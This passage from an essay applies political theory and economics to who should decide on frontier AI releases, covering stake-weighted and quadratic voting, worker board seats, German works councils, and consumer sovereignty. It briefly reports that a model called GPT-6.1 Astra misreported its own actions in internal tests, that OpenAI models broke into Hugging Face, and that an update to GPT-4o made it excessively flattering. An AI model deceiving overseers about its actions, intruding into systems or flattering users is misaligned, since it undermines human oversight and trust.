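On this view, equal votes are right when stakes are roughly equal, as Brighouse and Fleurbaey think they are in national elections. By the same reasoning, if a frontier AI model might cause a catastrophe that kills people indiscriminately, votes on that risk should be close to equal, because nearly everyone's life is at stake. But human translators have far more at stake than anyone else in how quickly a model is allowed to replace them, so they should have a larger say in that decision.

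Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, defend weighting votes by stake as a way to give people more control over their own lives. They imagine three people voting on three proposals. Each proposal matters greatly to a different person, who supports it, and slightly to the other two, who oppose it. Equal votes defeat all three proposals, while weighted votes pass them all, so each person gets the result that matters most to her. People with equal votes could get the same result by trading them, which works among legislators who meet every week, but a translator has little to offer millions of strangers in exchange for their votes.

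### Who measures the stakes?

The result in the table depends on the numbers, and everyone involved has a reason to change them. If each customer claimed to gain 5 instead of 2, the release would pass by 10 to 9. If an official put the translator's loss at 3, it would pass by 4 to 3. Brighouse and Fleurbaey point out that once the weights are set, nobody gains by voting insincerely. But people would then fight over how to set the weights, and whoever set them could decide the result without voting.

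A person's stake in a frontier AI release depends on how likely the model is to cause harm, and informed people differ widely about that. It also depends on what counts as a good life and how much priority the worst-off should have. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept that a theory of justice must settle those questions. Angell and Huseby object that people disagree about justice, and that using one theory to set how much each person's say counts takes away their chance to decide the matter together.

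Angell and Huseby also object that Brighouse and Fleurbaey give extra weight to people who are badly off even when a decision barely affects them. This seems mistaken, because in the proof a person whom the decision barely affects has almost no weight, however poor she is. The objection about choosing a theory of justice is harder to answer. Angell and Huseby's own proposal avoids it only in part, since someone must still compare a translator's career with a customer's convenience. They concede that collecting the data could be very difficult and might intrude on people's privacy.

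Another worry is that matching influence to stakes would favor the rich, since an investor could lose a fortune if a release is delayed. Angell and Huseby reply that losing a large sum may have little effect on a billionaire's life, and that autonomy matters more to people who have little of it. They admit that some rich people would still have more influence than some poor people.

A large stake can be a reason to exclude someone from a decision. David Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, observes that job candidates do not sit on the committee that chooses among them, and that employees of a firm bidding for a government contract take no part in awarding it. They can demand fair consideration but not a vote. A developer's owners and staff are in a similar position to the bidders. They may well have more money at stake in a release, per person, than anyone else,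 and this makes them poor judges of how much risk other people should bear.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey offer proportionality as a general guideline and do not insist on exact weights, which makes it easier to defend. A regulator can recognise that translators need a hearing, and perhaps compensation, without calculating how many votes each of them deserves.

### Equal groups and unequal people

Some people might try to avoid measuring stakes by giving each group the same share of the vote. Suppose a council gives a quarter each to a laboratory's owners, its 5,000 employees, its users and the public, which has 8 billion members. The groups are equal, but the people in them are not:

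8,000,000,000 ÷ 5,000 = 1,600,000

Each employee's vote weighs 1.6 million times as much as that of a member of the public. Employees also vote as members of the public, and most probably vote as users too, but these extra votes add little to their influence. Voting in more than one group matters more for users. If there were a billion users, each would have nine times the influence of a person who had never used a model, with eight parts coming from their vote as a user and one from their vote as a member of the public.

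Under the proportionality principle, the employees' share of such a council would be justified only if each employee had about 1.6 million times as much at stake as the average person. If the release made a difference worth $10 to the average person, it would have to make a difference worth $16 million to each employee.

*On the Democratic Weights of Nations* (Kurz, Maaser and Napel, 2015) calculates the weights that delegates of different-sized groups need if every individual is to have equal influence. If people's preferences are independent, weights should follow the square root of each group's size. The public is 1.6 million times as numerous as the laboratory's employees, so its delegate would need about 1,265 times the weight of theirs. This is less than proportional because a large, varied group tends to have a delegate near the middle of opinion, where votes are often decided. But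 if people within each group think alike and the groups disagree, weights should quickly approach proportion to size. That seems the better assumption for a laboratory whose employees all depend on its success, and it would give the public's delegate 1.6 million times the weight of the employees' delegate.

A council that gives each group equal weight doesn't give each person an equal say, but it might still be useful for ensuring that each group is heard, or for letting a small group block a decision that would ruin it.

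### Letting voters show how much they care

Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca proposed in 2014 that everyone should have the same total voting power and divide it among the decisions that affect them. Angell and Huseby reject this as an ideal, because a person whose life depends on many decisions would have less control over each. But the proposal is practical in one respect, because nobody has to investigate anyone else's stakes.

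Quadratic voting is a more exact scheme of this kind. Each person receives the same number of credits and can cast several votes on one issue, but *v* votes use *v*² credits. Someone with 100 credits could cast ten votes on a single issue or one vote on each of a hundred issues.

*Quadratic Voting* (Lalley and Weyl, 2018) explains why *v* votes should cost *v*² credits. Suppose winning is worth 2*u* credits to a voter, and she thinks each vote she buys has a small chance *p* of changing the result. She chooses *v* to make 2*puv* − *v*² as large as possible, which gives *v* = *pu*, so she buys votes in proportion to how much she cares. In the earlier example, the translator would buy four and a half votes for each customer's one, and the release would fail by 9 to 4 without anyone measuring her loss.

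Other prices distort the result. If *v* votes cost *v*⁴, the translator would buy only about 1.65 votes for each customer's one, and the release would pass. As the price becomes even steeper, people end up casting one vote each. If each vote costs barely more than the last, the person who cares most gets her way regardless of everyone else. Lalley and Weyl prove that only a quadratic price always favours the option with the higher total value, provided all voters agree on the chance that a vote will matter. They also cite laboratory experiments in which people bought votes roughly in proportion to how much they cared, with some noise.

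Quadratic voting discourages exaggeration because credits spent on one issue can't be spent on the next. This works only if there is a next issue. Lalley and Weyl assume many decisions, each of little consequence, whereas major model releases are few and may have grave consequences. If one release were the only issue on the ballot and unspent credits were worthless, the translator and both customers would each spend all 100 credits on ten votes. The release would pass by 20 to 10, just as it did with equal votes.

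Allies can also save credits by splitting votes among themselves. One person needs 81 credits to cast nine votes, but nine people can cast one each for a total of 9, so someone who could register false voters would gain a lot. Weyl's modelling suggests that collusion usually does only slight damage, and Lalley and Weyl consider their scheme much more robust than earlier ones. They give out credits because selling votes for real money would bring back the advantage of the rich. Credits measure how much people care, which may differ from what they have at stake. For example, a person who hasn't heard that a model could replace her won't spend any credits on stopping it.

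Democrats in Colorado's legislature used quadratic voting to divide a small sum among many spending bills, a task that suited it well. An earlier ballot had left them with a "big blob" of bills with similar totals, according to The Colorado Sun. They switched to quadratic voting in 2019, and each member divided 100 credits among the bills, as Colorado Politics' *Quadratic voting, or how General Assembly Democrats decide what to fund* (2021) describes. In January 2024 a Denver court ruled the system illegal, and the Democrats replaced it, as Colorado Politics' *The votes are in and here's what Colorado lawmakers want to spend* (2024) reports. Lalley and Weyl themselves advise against using quadratic voting for high-stakes political or corporate decisions without more small experiments first.

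### Who decides who may vote?

All of these schemes need a list of voters. People who disagree about the list could vote on it, but somebody would first have to decide who may take part in that vote, and so on without end. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. Arrhenius's *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered* gives the example of Stockholm's referendum on charging drivers to enter the city. City residents could vote but commuters from the suburbs could not, though many people thought they should have been allowed to.

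The people entitled to vote on a model release could include only the developer's customers, all American citizens, or everyone alive. A majority of Americans might vote to exclude foreigners, but the result would not justify having let only Americans vote on that question.

The political scientist Frederick Whelan concluded in 1983 that democratic theory cannot settle who should get a vote. Arrhenius disagrees, separating democracy as a method of deciding from democracy as an ideal of how power should be shared. A vote can't be used to choose its own voters, but people can argue about which set of voters comes closest to the ideal, as they do about other questions of justice. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's principle is one such ideal. It gives people power in proportion to their stakes, and none to those without a stake, so it settles both who votes and how much each vote counts. But somebody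 must still apply the principle, and their authority to do so can't come from the vote they are setting up.

Miller thinks it is too narrow to ask only who may vote. He also asks where a decision applies and which issues the voters may decide. If a decision affects people who have no vote, one remedy is to give them a vote, and another is to stop the decision from affecting them. For instance, the European Union can restrict a model within its own market without Europeans needing a vote in Washington. Such restrictions work much better for ordinary services than for cyberattacks or published weights, which cross borders easily.

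Changing borders does not help people who have not been born. Brighouse and Fleurbaey want trustees to represent them in proportion to their stakes. Taken literally, this would let the trustees outvote the living by ten to one if, for every person alive today, a release affected ten future people just as much. Brighouse and Fleurbaey prefer to make the whole electorate the trustee for future generations, which leaves everyone's relative power unchanged. But future people are then protected only as far as today's voters choose to consider them.

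### Different stakeholders for different decisions

In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) apply social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, to AI development. They divide development into stages, including deciding whether to allow a use at all, choosing training data, shaping the model's values and deciding whether to deploy it. Their stakeholders are everyone affected, including the public, and a group's weight can change from one stage to the next. For example, people who supplied data might count for more in choosing training data, and people exposed to a model's errors in deciding on deployment. Advocacy groups or regulators could represent the public on technical questions.

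Bachmann and colleagues doubt that equal treatment of voters, the condition May started from, is always appropriate here. It rules out giving extra weight to people whom a system affects more, and a developer can satisfy it by ignoring everyone equally. They therefore look for rules that give each group some real influence. One such rule is that a group making up a given percentage of the stakeholders, suitably weighted, should be able to influence at least that percentage of decisions. In their formal model, the developer is not a stakeholder because it already controls the system.

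For deployment, they suggest that stakeholders agree, before development starts, on what to measure and what results a system must achieve. Each person could name the highest error rate they would accept, and the group could adopt the middle answer. If five people named 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 per cent, the limit would be 3 per cent. If the last person had said 50 instead, the limit would still be 3, but the average would have risen from 3 to 12. Using the middle answer protects against exaggeration by ignoring how strongly people feel, so it would not have helped the translator. After testing, the group might also need to decide whether the system had met the limit.

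Bachmann and colleagues would require separate approval for each use of a general-purpose system. That is manageable for software that screens job applications, but a frontier model has too many uses to approve one at a time before release. Nobody would seek approval for some of the worst uses, such as planning a cyberattack.

They have not tested the approach on a real system. They also leave open how to identify the stakeholders at each stage, how to judge their relative importance and how to learn what non-experts want on technical questions. They say people should set the weights democratically, perhaps through a council that deliberates with expert advice. But somebody would have to choose that council, which raises the boundary problem again.

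## Do workers have a claim of their own?

One way to avoid the boundary problem is to consider only a company's employees, since its payroll shows who they are. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind together had about 26,000 employees in July 2026, judging by LinkedIn. Some philosophers argue that employees should help govern a firm because they take its orders every day. That argument doesn't obviously cover a translator who loses work to a model, because she doesn't take orders from the company that built it. Lab employees and workers elsewhere therefore need separate treatment.

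### The analogy between firms and states

Robert Dahl gave the argument its best-known form in *A Preface to Economic Democracy* (1985). He held that if democracy is justified in governing a state, it is also justified in governing a firm. González-Ricoy (2014), in *Firms, States, and Democracy*, sets out the reasoning, which in simplified form runs:

1. Firms resemble states in certain respects, such as the power that managers have over employees.
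2. Those respects are enough to justify democracy in a state.
3. No difference between firms and states cancels that justification.
4. So employees should have a democratic say in governing the firm.

The analogy works well against objections that would also rule out democracy in a state. Some people say that employees lack the expertise to run a company, but most voters couldn't run a central bank either. Others say that only those who supply the capital should govern. The American founder John Jay thought much the same about countries, and few people now agree with him. (Why investors own most firms is a separate matter.)

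Elizabeth Anderson described this power in *Private Government* (2017). She says a government exists wherever some people can give orders to others and punish disobedience, and it is private when the people who take the orders have no say in it. Most American employers can fire workers for almost any reason, including what those workers do at home. The Ford Motor Company once sent inspectors to workers' houses to check that they were clean and sober enough to qualify for its $5 daily wage. Anderson accepts that large firms need managers who can reassign people quickly, but she points out that this doesn't explain why employers have power over workers' private lives. She wants employees to have a voice, and considers Germany's codetermination laws a successful example. These laws give employees seats on company boards or binding rights through elected works councils.

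Hélène Landemore and Isabelle Ferreras considered six objections to the analogy in *In Defense of Workplace Democracy* (2016), including that shareholders own the firm, that workers agree to their contracts and that workers can quit. They found none of them convincing. But they were writing about workers in general, and the objection that workers can quit is much stronger when applied to AI researchers.

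### Quitting and consent

The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz argued in 1972 that an employer has no more authority over a typist than a customer has over a grocer, since either side can end the relationship. González-Ricoy (2021), in *Little Republics*, replies that an employer can remove an employee from the firm, but an employee cannot remove the employer by quitting. An employee who quits may also struggle to find other work, and long unemployment can damage the rest of her career.

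Few of these obstacles to quitting matter much to leading AI researchers. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *Understanding the claims about labor markets in debates on 'Private Government'*, Anderson thinks only a small minority of workers can realistically leave. Leading AI researchers are surely in that minority. Rival companies want to hire them, and some can start their own. John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI, left it and later started Thinking Machines. California, where many of these researchers work, does not let employers stop people from joining a competitor. Still, work visas and shares they have not yet earned hold some of them back.

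González-Ricoy argues that a few people's freedom to leave does not remove everyone else's need for a say. The actor Gérard Depardieu quickly obtained Russian citizenship in 2013, but ordinary French citizens still needed a vote. This is a good reason to give workers in general some rights, but a weaker reason to give AI researchers special rights, since most of those who would receive them are unusually free to leave.

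He has another argument that does apply to them. A dictatorship that lets its people leave is somewhat less objectionable than an equally ruthless one that doesn't, but its ruler's power still needs checks because the people who stay live under it every day. By the same reasoning, an AI researcher has a claim to some say over how her company treats her, although a warehouse worker with no other job to go to has a stronger one.

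Employees, unlike citizens, also sign a contract, but no contract can foresee everything, so managers fill the gaps as they go. An engineer who joined a company to build medical software might find herself working on a military project. Anderson adds that agreeing to one of the available options does not make the options fair. Under the old law of marriage, a wife lost the right to own property or make contracts in her own name. She had agreed to marry, but the law offered her no better terms, and easier divorce would not have made the existing ones just. AI researchers can bargain over pay far better than most people, but moving to a rival developer would rarely give them a vote on how the company is run.

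### Power over staff and power over the public

Even if employees are entitled to help govern the firm, it doesn't follow that they should decide whether it releases a model. The analogy rests on the orders that managers give to staff, and a release is not such an order. Writing about firms in general, González-Ricoy (2014) argues that if a firm's effects on outsiders justify a say in its decisions, they justify one for everybody affected, not for its workers in particular.

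A defender of the analogy could answer that citizens vote on their country's foreign policy, even though much of it affects foreigners. On this view, employees should likewise have authority over everything the firm does. But foreigners can reasonably complain about being left out, and in this case nearly everyone is an outsider. Letting Anthropic's roughly 5,600 employees decide on releases would replace a very small group of decision-makers with a larger one that depends on the same customers for its income.

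The analogy fits some other decisions much better. A developer's staff are usually the first workers whose jobs a new model changes. If managers use the model to track programmers' output, or to do work that junior researchers used to do, those employees have as strong a claim to a say as any other workers. The analogy also supports protecting an employee who refuses to work on a model she considers dangerous.

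Lab employees matter to the public because they see test results before anyone outside does. OpenAI's researchers raised the concerns that led the company to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra. Their early access makes them valuable monitors, in Fama and Jensen's sense, and they need a safe way to report what they find. But as Brighouse and Fleurbaey argued, knowledge does not entitle them to extra votes.

### What happened when workers got seats on boards

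German companies above a certain size have two boards. An executive board runs the company, and a supervisory board appoints the executives, can dismiss them and often approves large investments. Workers elect a third of the supervisory board in companies with 500 to 2,000 employees and half of it in larger ones, where the chair, who generally represents the shareholders, can break a tie. Anthropic and OpenAI each have well over 2,000 employees, so under these rules their workers would elect half the board. If that board had to approve a release, the workers' directors could generally stop it only by winning over a shareholder representative.

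In 1979, Michael Jensen (Fama's co-author) and William Meckling predicted that under codetermination workers would use up the firm's assets, investors would stop supplying capital, and output and wages would fall. This is hard to test by comparing companies with and without worker directors, because they also differ in size, age and industry.

A change in German law in August 1994 made a fairer comparison possible. Until then, nearly all stock corporations had to give workers a third of the seats on the supervisory board, even if they had fewer than 500 employees. The reform ended this rule for small corporations founded after August 10 but kept it for existing ones. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) compares corporations founded shortly before the change with those founded shortly after. As a check, it also examines limited liability companies founded in the same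 periods, because the reform did not affect them.

Giving workers board seats made little difference to pay. Jäger and colleagues estimated that it raised wages by between 0.4 and 2.3 per cent, too little to distinguish from zero, and their main comparisons rule out an effect above 4 per cent. Workers' share of the firm's income did not rise either. Firms with worker directors had, if anything, more capital, and their output per worker was 2 to 8 per cent higher, the opposite of what Jensen and Meckling predicted. But fewer than a tenth of the firms grew beyond 500 employees, so these results may not apply to a company with thousands.

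Finland tried a milder version in 1991, when it gave workers in firms with at least 150 employees a right to representation on boards or advisory councils. Harju, Jäger and Schoefer (2025), in *Voice at Work*, compared changes in these firms with changes in smaller ones. Labour productivity rose in the covered firms, and they pushed out fewer workers during the recession that followed. But workers were no less likely to quit, which is surprising if people quit because nobody listens to them.

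Jäger and Schoefer (2026), in *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*, add that the Finnish law slightly raised wages. Firms and workers there negotiate the form of representation, and they usually agree to arrangements that involve more information sharing than formal power. The gain in productivity is therefore stronger evidence for consulting employees than for giving them control.

Jäger and Schoefer also worked with Shakked Noy to look for effects on whole economies. They studied ten major reforms, using data on 14 European democracies from 1960 to 2019, and found no significant effect on growth in wages, productivity or income per person, though the estimates are imprecise. One likely reason for the small effects is that shareholders can nearly always outvote the workers' directors. Another is that many European firms already listened to their workers informally.

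This evidence makes it unlikely that a few worker directors would ruin an AI developer. The studies measured wages, investment, productivity and jobs, but not harm to people outside the firm, so they don't show whether worker directors would make a developer more careful. German supervisory boards often decide unanimously. A worker director might warn the other directors about a dangerous model, or might want to release it as much as they do.

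### What a German works council can block

Workers elsewhere usually encounter AI through their own employer, so the firm–state analogy supports their claim. Their manager decides whether a model will assign their shifts, evaluate their work or replace them. In Germany, employees in any workplace with at least five permanent staff can elect a works council to negotiate over such decisions. About 40 per cent of German workers have one. In 2015 the share was 9 per cent in workplaces with 5 to 50 employees and 89 per cent in those with more than 500.

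Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026) advises employers to check early whether they must involve the council. Under Germany's Works Constitution Act, the answer depends on what the AI system does:

| What the employer wants to do | What the works council can do |
|---|---|
| Plan to use AI at work | Demand information and consultation, and bring in an expert at the employer's expense, but not block the plan |
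| Introduce software that can monitor staff | Block it until the two sides agree or a conciliation committee decides |
| Use AI to set criteria for hiring or transfers | Withhold agreement to the criteria, with the same committee deciding disputes |
| Hire or transfer someone | Refuse consent on certain legal grounds, so that the employer has to go to court |
| Dismiss someone | Object, which can let the employee keep working while she sues |
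| Reorganise in a way that seriously harms staff | Usually force the employer to compensate them, but not stop the reorganisation |

Works councils' power over monitoring applies most widely, because most workplace AI records what its users do. But in January 2024 a works council asked a Hamburg labour court to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT, and the court refused. Employees used private accounts that the employer could not see and so could not use to monitor them. A council has no general veto over AI and can't stop OpenAI from releasing a model.

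AI may also make it harder for workers to elect a works council. Several German regional courts have ruled that a workplace needs human managers on site before its staff can validly elect one, according to Simmons & Simmons' *No works council election for app/AI organisations*. The Cologne court applied this rule to a delivery business in March 2025. If an app assigns jobs and handles sick calls, there may be no local manager for a council to negotiate with. Workers whom software manages closely could then have less say over it than other workers do.

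The best evidence on councils and automation concerns industrial robots. *Organized Labor Versus Robots?* (Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker, 2025) compares workers in German plants that first installed robots between 2015 and 2018 with similar workers in the same industry and occupation elsewhere. It follows both groups over time, separately for plants with and without councils. Robots made production workers about 4 percentage points more likely to keep their jobs, but only in plants with councils. Councils also prevented pay cuts for older workers and those doing routine manual tasks, leaving their wages about 3.5 per cent higher than they would otherwise have been.

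The councils did not keep robots out. Plants with councils bought better robots than plants without them, and their productivity grew faster afterwards. They also trained a larger share of their workers, and this gap grew from about 5 percentage points to 15 around the time the robots arrived, then narrowed. Employees choose whether to elect a council, so some of these differences may come from the kinds of plants that have one. *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice* (Belloc, Burdin and Landini, 2023) found a similar pattern across more than 20,000 European workplaces, where those with employee representatives tended to use more advanced technology. Its data come from a single point in time, so they can't show that the representatives caused the difference.

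The effect of worker voice on how firms use AI is largely unstudied, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Worker Voice and AI Adoption*. For *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace*, Krzywdzinski and Wotschack (2026) surveyed 385 German companies in 2024 and 440 in 2025. The share using AI in regular operations rose from 50 to 62 per cent. The number with a special agreement on AI between management and the works council rose from 4 to 31, still a small minority. Some managements involved their councils regularly, while others didn't and clashed with them over issues such as performance monitoring and how long a pilot project should last.

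Among companies that gained productivity from AI, 40 per cent used some of the gain to cut staff and 70 per cent used it to reduce overtime. Every company in the survey had a council, so without a comparison group we cannot tell whether the councils account for this fairly mild result.

A works council also protects only the people in its own workplace. If a publisher's council saves the jobs of its staff translators, the publisher may send less work to freelancers, who have no council. Another publisher without a council might replace all its translators with AI and undercut the first publisher's prices. Protecting freelancers and workers at other companies requires rules that apply to every employer, or unions that bargain for a whole industry.

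### OpenAI's staff against its board

Lab employees in the United States have no works councils, but in November 2023 OpenAI's staff had more influence than a works council usually has. On November 17 the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter saying they might leave for Microsoft, which had promised them all jobs, unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. By November 22 Altman was set to return. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board, including Ilya Sutskever, who had changed his mind and signed the letter.

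González-Ricoy is right that one employee who quits leaves her boss in place. But when hundreds of OpenAI employees threatened to quit together, they forced out most of the board. They had this power because the company was worth little without them and because Microsoft's offer to hire them made the threat believable, not because any law gave it to them.

It is less clear whose interests the employees were serving. The board of OpenAI's non-profit had a duty to put its mission of benefiting humanity ahead of investors and staff. According to the employees' letter, the board had told managers that destroying the company could be consistent with that mission. The board explained itself badly, and its critics may have been right about Altman. But it was supposed to act for people outside the company, and the employees had no such duty.

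Many of them also had a lot of money at stake. Investors had been preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. Employees may still have signed out of loyalty to Altman or fear that years of work would be wasted. Since signing could protect both their principles and their savings, we can't tell from the signatures which mattered more.

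Shares create a similar problem whenever a company considers delaying a release. Suppose an employee owns $2 million of shares, and a six-month delay for more safety tests would reduce their value by 5 per cent. The delay would cost her $100,000 and mostly protect people she doesn't know. She might support it anyway, but someone without shares wouldn't face that loss.

Fear of losing shares can also keep employees quiet. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise not to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Altman apologised and the company dropped the terms. Employees are useful as monitors only if they can speak without risking their savings.

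### The letter of July 2026

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, 1,134 employees of AI companies published a letter to the US government (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The number of signatories soon reached 1,224. They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" the frontier of automated AI development.

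They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, although the headline of Gold's CNN report, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown in AI development*, suggested they did. The more modest request made it easier for people who disagreed about the size of the danger to sign.

Only a small part of the workforce signed the letter: 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's, according to a count quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Senior people were overrepresented. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed, according to Metz and Ghaffary's report for Bloomberg (2026), and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. Many of the signers were therefore agreeing with their bosses in public, whereas OpenAI's staff had defied their board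 in 2023. This makes the letter weak evidence of what employees could do against a company that wanted to go faster.

The request does suggest that employees who own shares can consider more than the value of those shares, which a slowdown might well reduce. But the request was fairly safe for them, because it committed nobody to slowing down, and a slowdown that applied to every company would not let rivals get ahead.

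The letter does not mention jobs or call for workers or the public to have a say in how fast AI develops. That is not a fault, because the signers were writing about a different danger. But translators and call-centre workers did not choose the signers and can't replace them, and the two groups' interests may conflict. If a company sells a model that does translators' work, the sales raise the value of its employees' shares and take away the translators' income.

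The two groups also differ in how much they need formal rights. In the German robot study, works councils made no difference to whether people kept their jobs when replacement workers were hard to find, because employers then had their own reasons to keep their staff. OpenAI's researchers were hard to replace in 2023. A translator whose customers can use a model instead is easy to replace, so threatening to quit gives her no leverage. If AI research becomes automated, as the letter's signers think it could, the researchers may lose their leverage just as the decisions become more dangerous. That is a reason to give them legal protection for raising concerns while they can still bargain for it.

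Translators would do better with representatives they choose themselves, through a union or professional association, in whatever public body sets the rules for releases. Board seats for lab employees would not solve the translator's problem, because a director elected by OpenAI's employees would have little reason to put translators first. Even on Germany's larger supervisory boards, where unions can nominate candidates from outside the company, the company's own workforce elects them.

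## Do customers already vote by buying?

A translator can refuse to pay for OpenAI's models, even though she has no seat on its board. Defenders of free markets argue that choices like hers already give the public better control over companies than an election could.

### The market as a daily election

The economist Ludwig von Mises wrote in *Human Action* (1949) that consumers determine what businesses produce "with every penny spent". Other people had called the market a democracy in which every penny is a ballot paper. Mises preferred to say that a democratic constitution is meant to give citizens the same supremacy over government that they already have over business as consumers. In his earlier book *Socialism*, quoted in The Free Market (2004), he wrote that entrepreneurs win control of the means of production only through "the consumers' ballot, held daily in the marketplace". On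 this view, Amodei and Altman did win an election of sorts. Investors paid for much of their companies' work, but in the hope of future customers.

The British economist William Harold Hutt named this idea "consumers' sovereignty" in 1936. He defined consumers as sovereign as long as they have not handed over to political institutions the power they have through buying or refusing to buy. Desmarais-Tremblay reports in *W. H. Hutt and the Conceptualization of Consumers' Sovereignty* that one early reviewer could not understand what Hutt meant. Persky (1993) explains in *Retrospectives* that Hutt cared less about efficiency than about who holds power in a free society, so his argument competes directly with the democratic arguments.

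The American economist James Buchanan (1954) compared voting and buying from the individual's point of view in *Vote et marché*, the French version of an article he wrote in English. A buyer gets what she chose, while a voter may have to live with what other people chose. A buyer can also divide her money among many goods, whereas a vote usually goes to one option and rules out the rest. And a buyer has more reason than a voter to think carefully, because she bears the consequences of her own mistakes. Buchanan concluded that markets leave individuals freer, though he thought voting might make people consider the general interest more.

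The argument that customers already vote by buying is strong when the question is which chatbot to use. One person can pay for Claude, another for ChatGPT and a third for neither, and none of them has to persuade the others. If they held a vote and all had to use the winner, at least one of them would probably be denied their choice for no good reason.

In November 2026 the Townhall columnist extended the argument to the direction of AI as a whole. The columnist called the free market "a different form of democracy" that shows people like Elon Musk what improvements the public wants, and concluded that AI "is already being driven democratically". The columnist also conceded that people's actions often contradict their stated opinions.

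Buchanan explained such contradictions with the example of a man who votes for prohibition but still visits his bootlegger. The man may not feel inconsistent, because he is choosing only for himself when he buys liquor and for everyone when he votes. Similarly, someone who uses ChatGPT every day may sincerely want the government to slow AI down, so her use of it does not show which policy she would choose for society.

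### Unequal purses and hidden qualities

Suppose a subscriber pays a developer $20 a month and a bank pays it $1 million a month. If each dollar is a vote, the bank has as many votes as 50,000 subscribers, and a person who uses only the free version has none. Hutt thought that the community ultimately controlled production and that most of its members were poor. His argument works better for bread, which rich and poor people buy in similar amounts, than for AI models, on which a large company can spend thousands of times as much as a household.

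Buchanan accepted that buyers are usually unequal, but he called this an inequality of power and not of freedom, since nobody forces a poor buyer to do anything. The distinction doesn't help much here, because the dispute over frontier AI is about power. A better reply is that a government can redistribute income and then let people spend it as they like. That would deal with the inequality, but buyers would still have trouble judging what they buy.

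Customers can reward or punish only what they notice. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts that many users found the new version too flattering to use and complained. OpenAI withdrew the update. Mises would have expected the withdrawal, since anyone could see the flattery.

It is hard to treat using a model as a vote for it when users may not know which model they are using. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, reports that in September 2025 the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system might move a sensitive conversation to a different model partway through, whichever model the user had picked. Users generally can't inspect such settings and have to guess at them from the answers they get.

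Customers are in an even worse position to judge dangers. OpenAI's researchers needed internal tests to find out how GPT-6.1 Astra misreported its own actions, and a customer asking for a recipe might never have noticed. Independent evaluators could publish safety ratings, as they do for cars, but a perfectly informed customer might still buy a model that helps hackers. Drivers read crash-test ratings mainly to protect themselves, whereas a rating of how much a model helps hackers mostly concerns other people's safety.

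### Costs for people who buy nothing

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who are not party to a transaction. Suppose that 1,000 people buy a product and each gains $50 from it after paying the price, while 100,000 other people each lose $2:

Gain to buyers: 1,000 × $50 = $50,000

Loss to others: 100,000 × $2 = $200,000

Leaving aside the seller's profit, the sale makes people $150,000 worse off in total. It still happens because the 100,000 people have no part in it. Externalities can also be good. For example, patients may benefit from a drug that a model helped to discover, and in that case a developer might release too little.

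Economists have known about this problem for a century and have several remedies. Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if bargaining cost nothing, the people affected would reach an efficient deal themselves. In the example, if each of the 100,000 put in $1, they could pay each buyer $100 to give up the product. The buyers would get $100 instead of $50, and the others would lose $1 instead of $2. The seller would want a share too, and the gains are large enough to provide one. But finding and organising 100,000 people would cost far more than $1 each, and each would rather let the others pay. Coase stressed that bargaining costs often prevent a deal. With a frontier model, people can't tell beforehand whose hospital a cyberattack will hit, and paying companies to withhold dangerous models would reward them for building more.

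A tax avoids the need to bargain. Each sale in the example does $200 of harm, so the government could charge $200 per sale, and nobody who gains only $50 would buy. If the others lost 20 cents each instead of $2, the tax would be $20 and the sales would rightly continue. But this works only if the government can estimate the harm and the harm rises with sales. One customer planning a cyberattack can do more damage than millions of customers doing homework, and the same tax on every sale would barely discourage the attacker. Once people have copied an open-weight model, there may be no sale to tax.

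Liability looks more promising for AI, because the developer pays only if harm occurs and usually knows more than the government about how to prevent it. If courts made developers pay for all the damage their models caused, the cost would enter into prices and release decisions. The difficulty, which the economist Steven Shavell called the judgment-proof problem in 1986, is that nobody can pay more than they have. Imagine a company worth $100 billion whose new model has a 1 in 100 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage:

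Expected damage: 1% × $10 trillion = $100 billion

Company's expected loss: 1% × $100 billion = $1 billion

If the company expected to earn $2 billion from the model, it would gain by releasing it, even though the expected damage is 50 times as large. Compulsory insurance would help with smaller accidents, but no insurer could pay $10 trillion either. The case for public rules that apply before a release, rather than reliance on liability, therefore grows stronger with the size of the possible disaster.

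None of these remedies does much for the translator, whose case for help rests on fairness. Economists don't usually treat income lost to a cheaper competitor as an externality that needs correcting, because her customers save roughly what she loses. Courts generally don't treat it as grounds for a claim either, so a baker can't sue a rival for selling cheaper bread.

### Products that buyers wish did not exist

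So far the argument has assumed that buyers at least benefit from what they buy. An experiment in *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on this. The researchers asked more than 1,000 American college students how much money they would need to switch off TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. They would later draw an amount at random and offer it only to a student whose answers implied she would accept. The students therefore had a reason to answer honestly, since exaggerating could make them miss an offer they would have liked.

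The researchers then varied what the other participants would do. In one version, the researchers would also ask the others at the student's university to switch off. In another, all the participants, including the student, would switch off together. The table gives the average answers of students who used each platform.

| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to switch off alone | $55 | $47 |
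| Payment needed if the researchers also asked the others | $39 | $37 |
| What users would pay for everyone to switch off | $24 | $6 |

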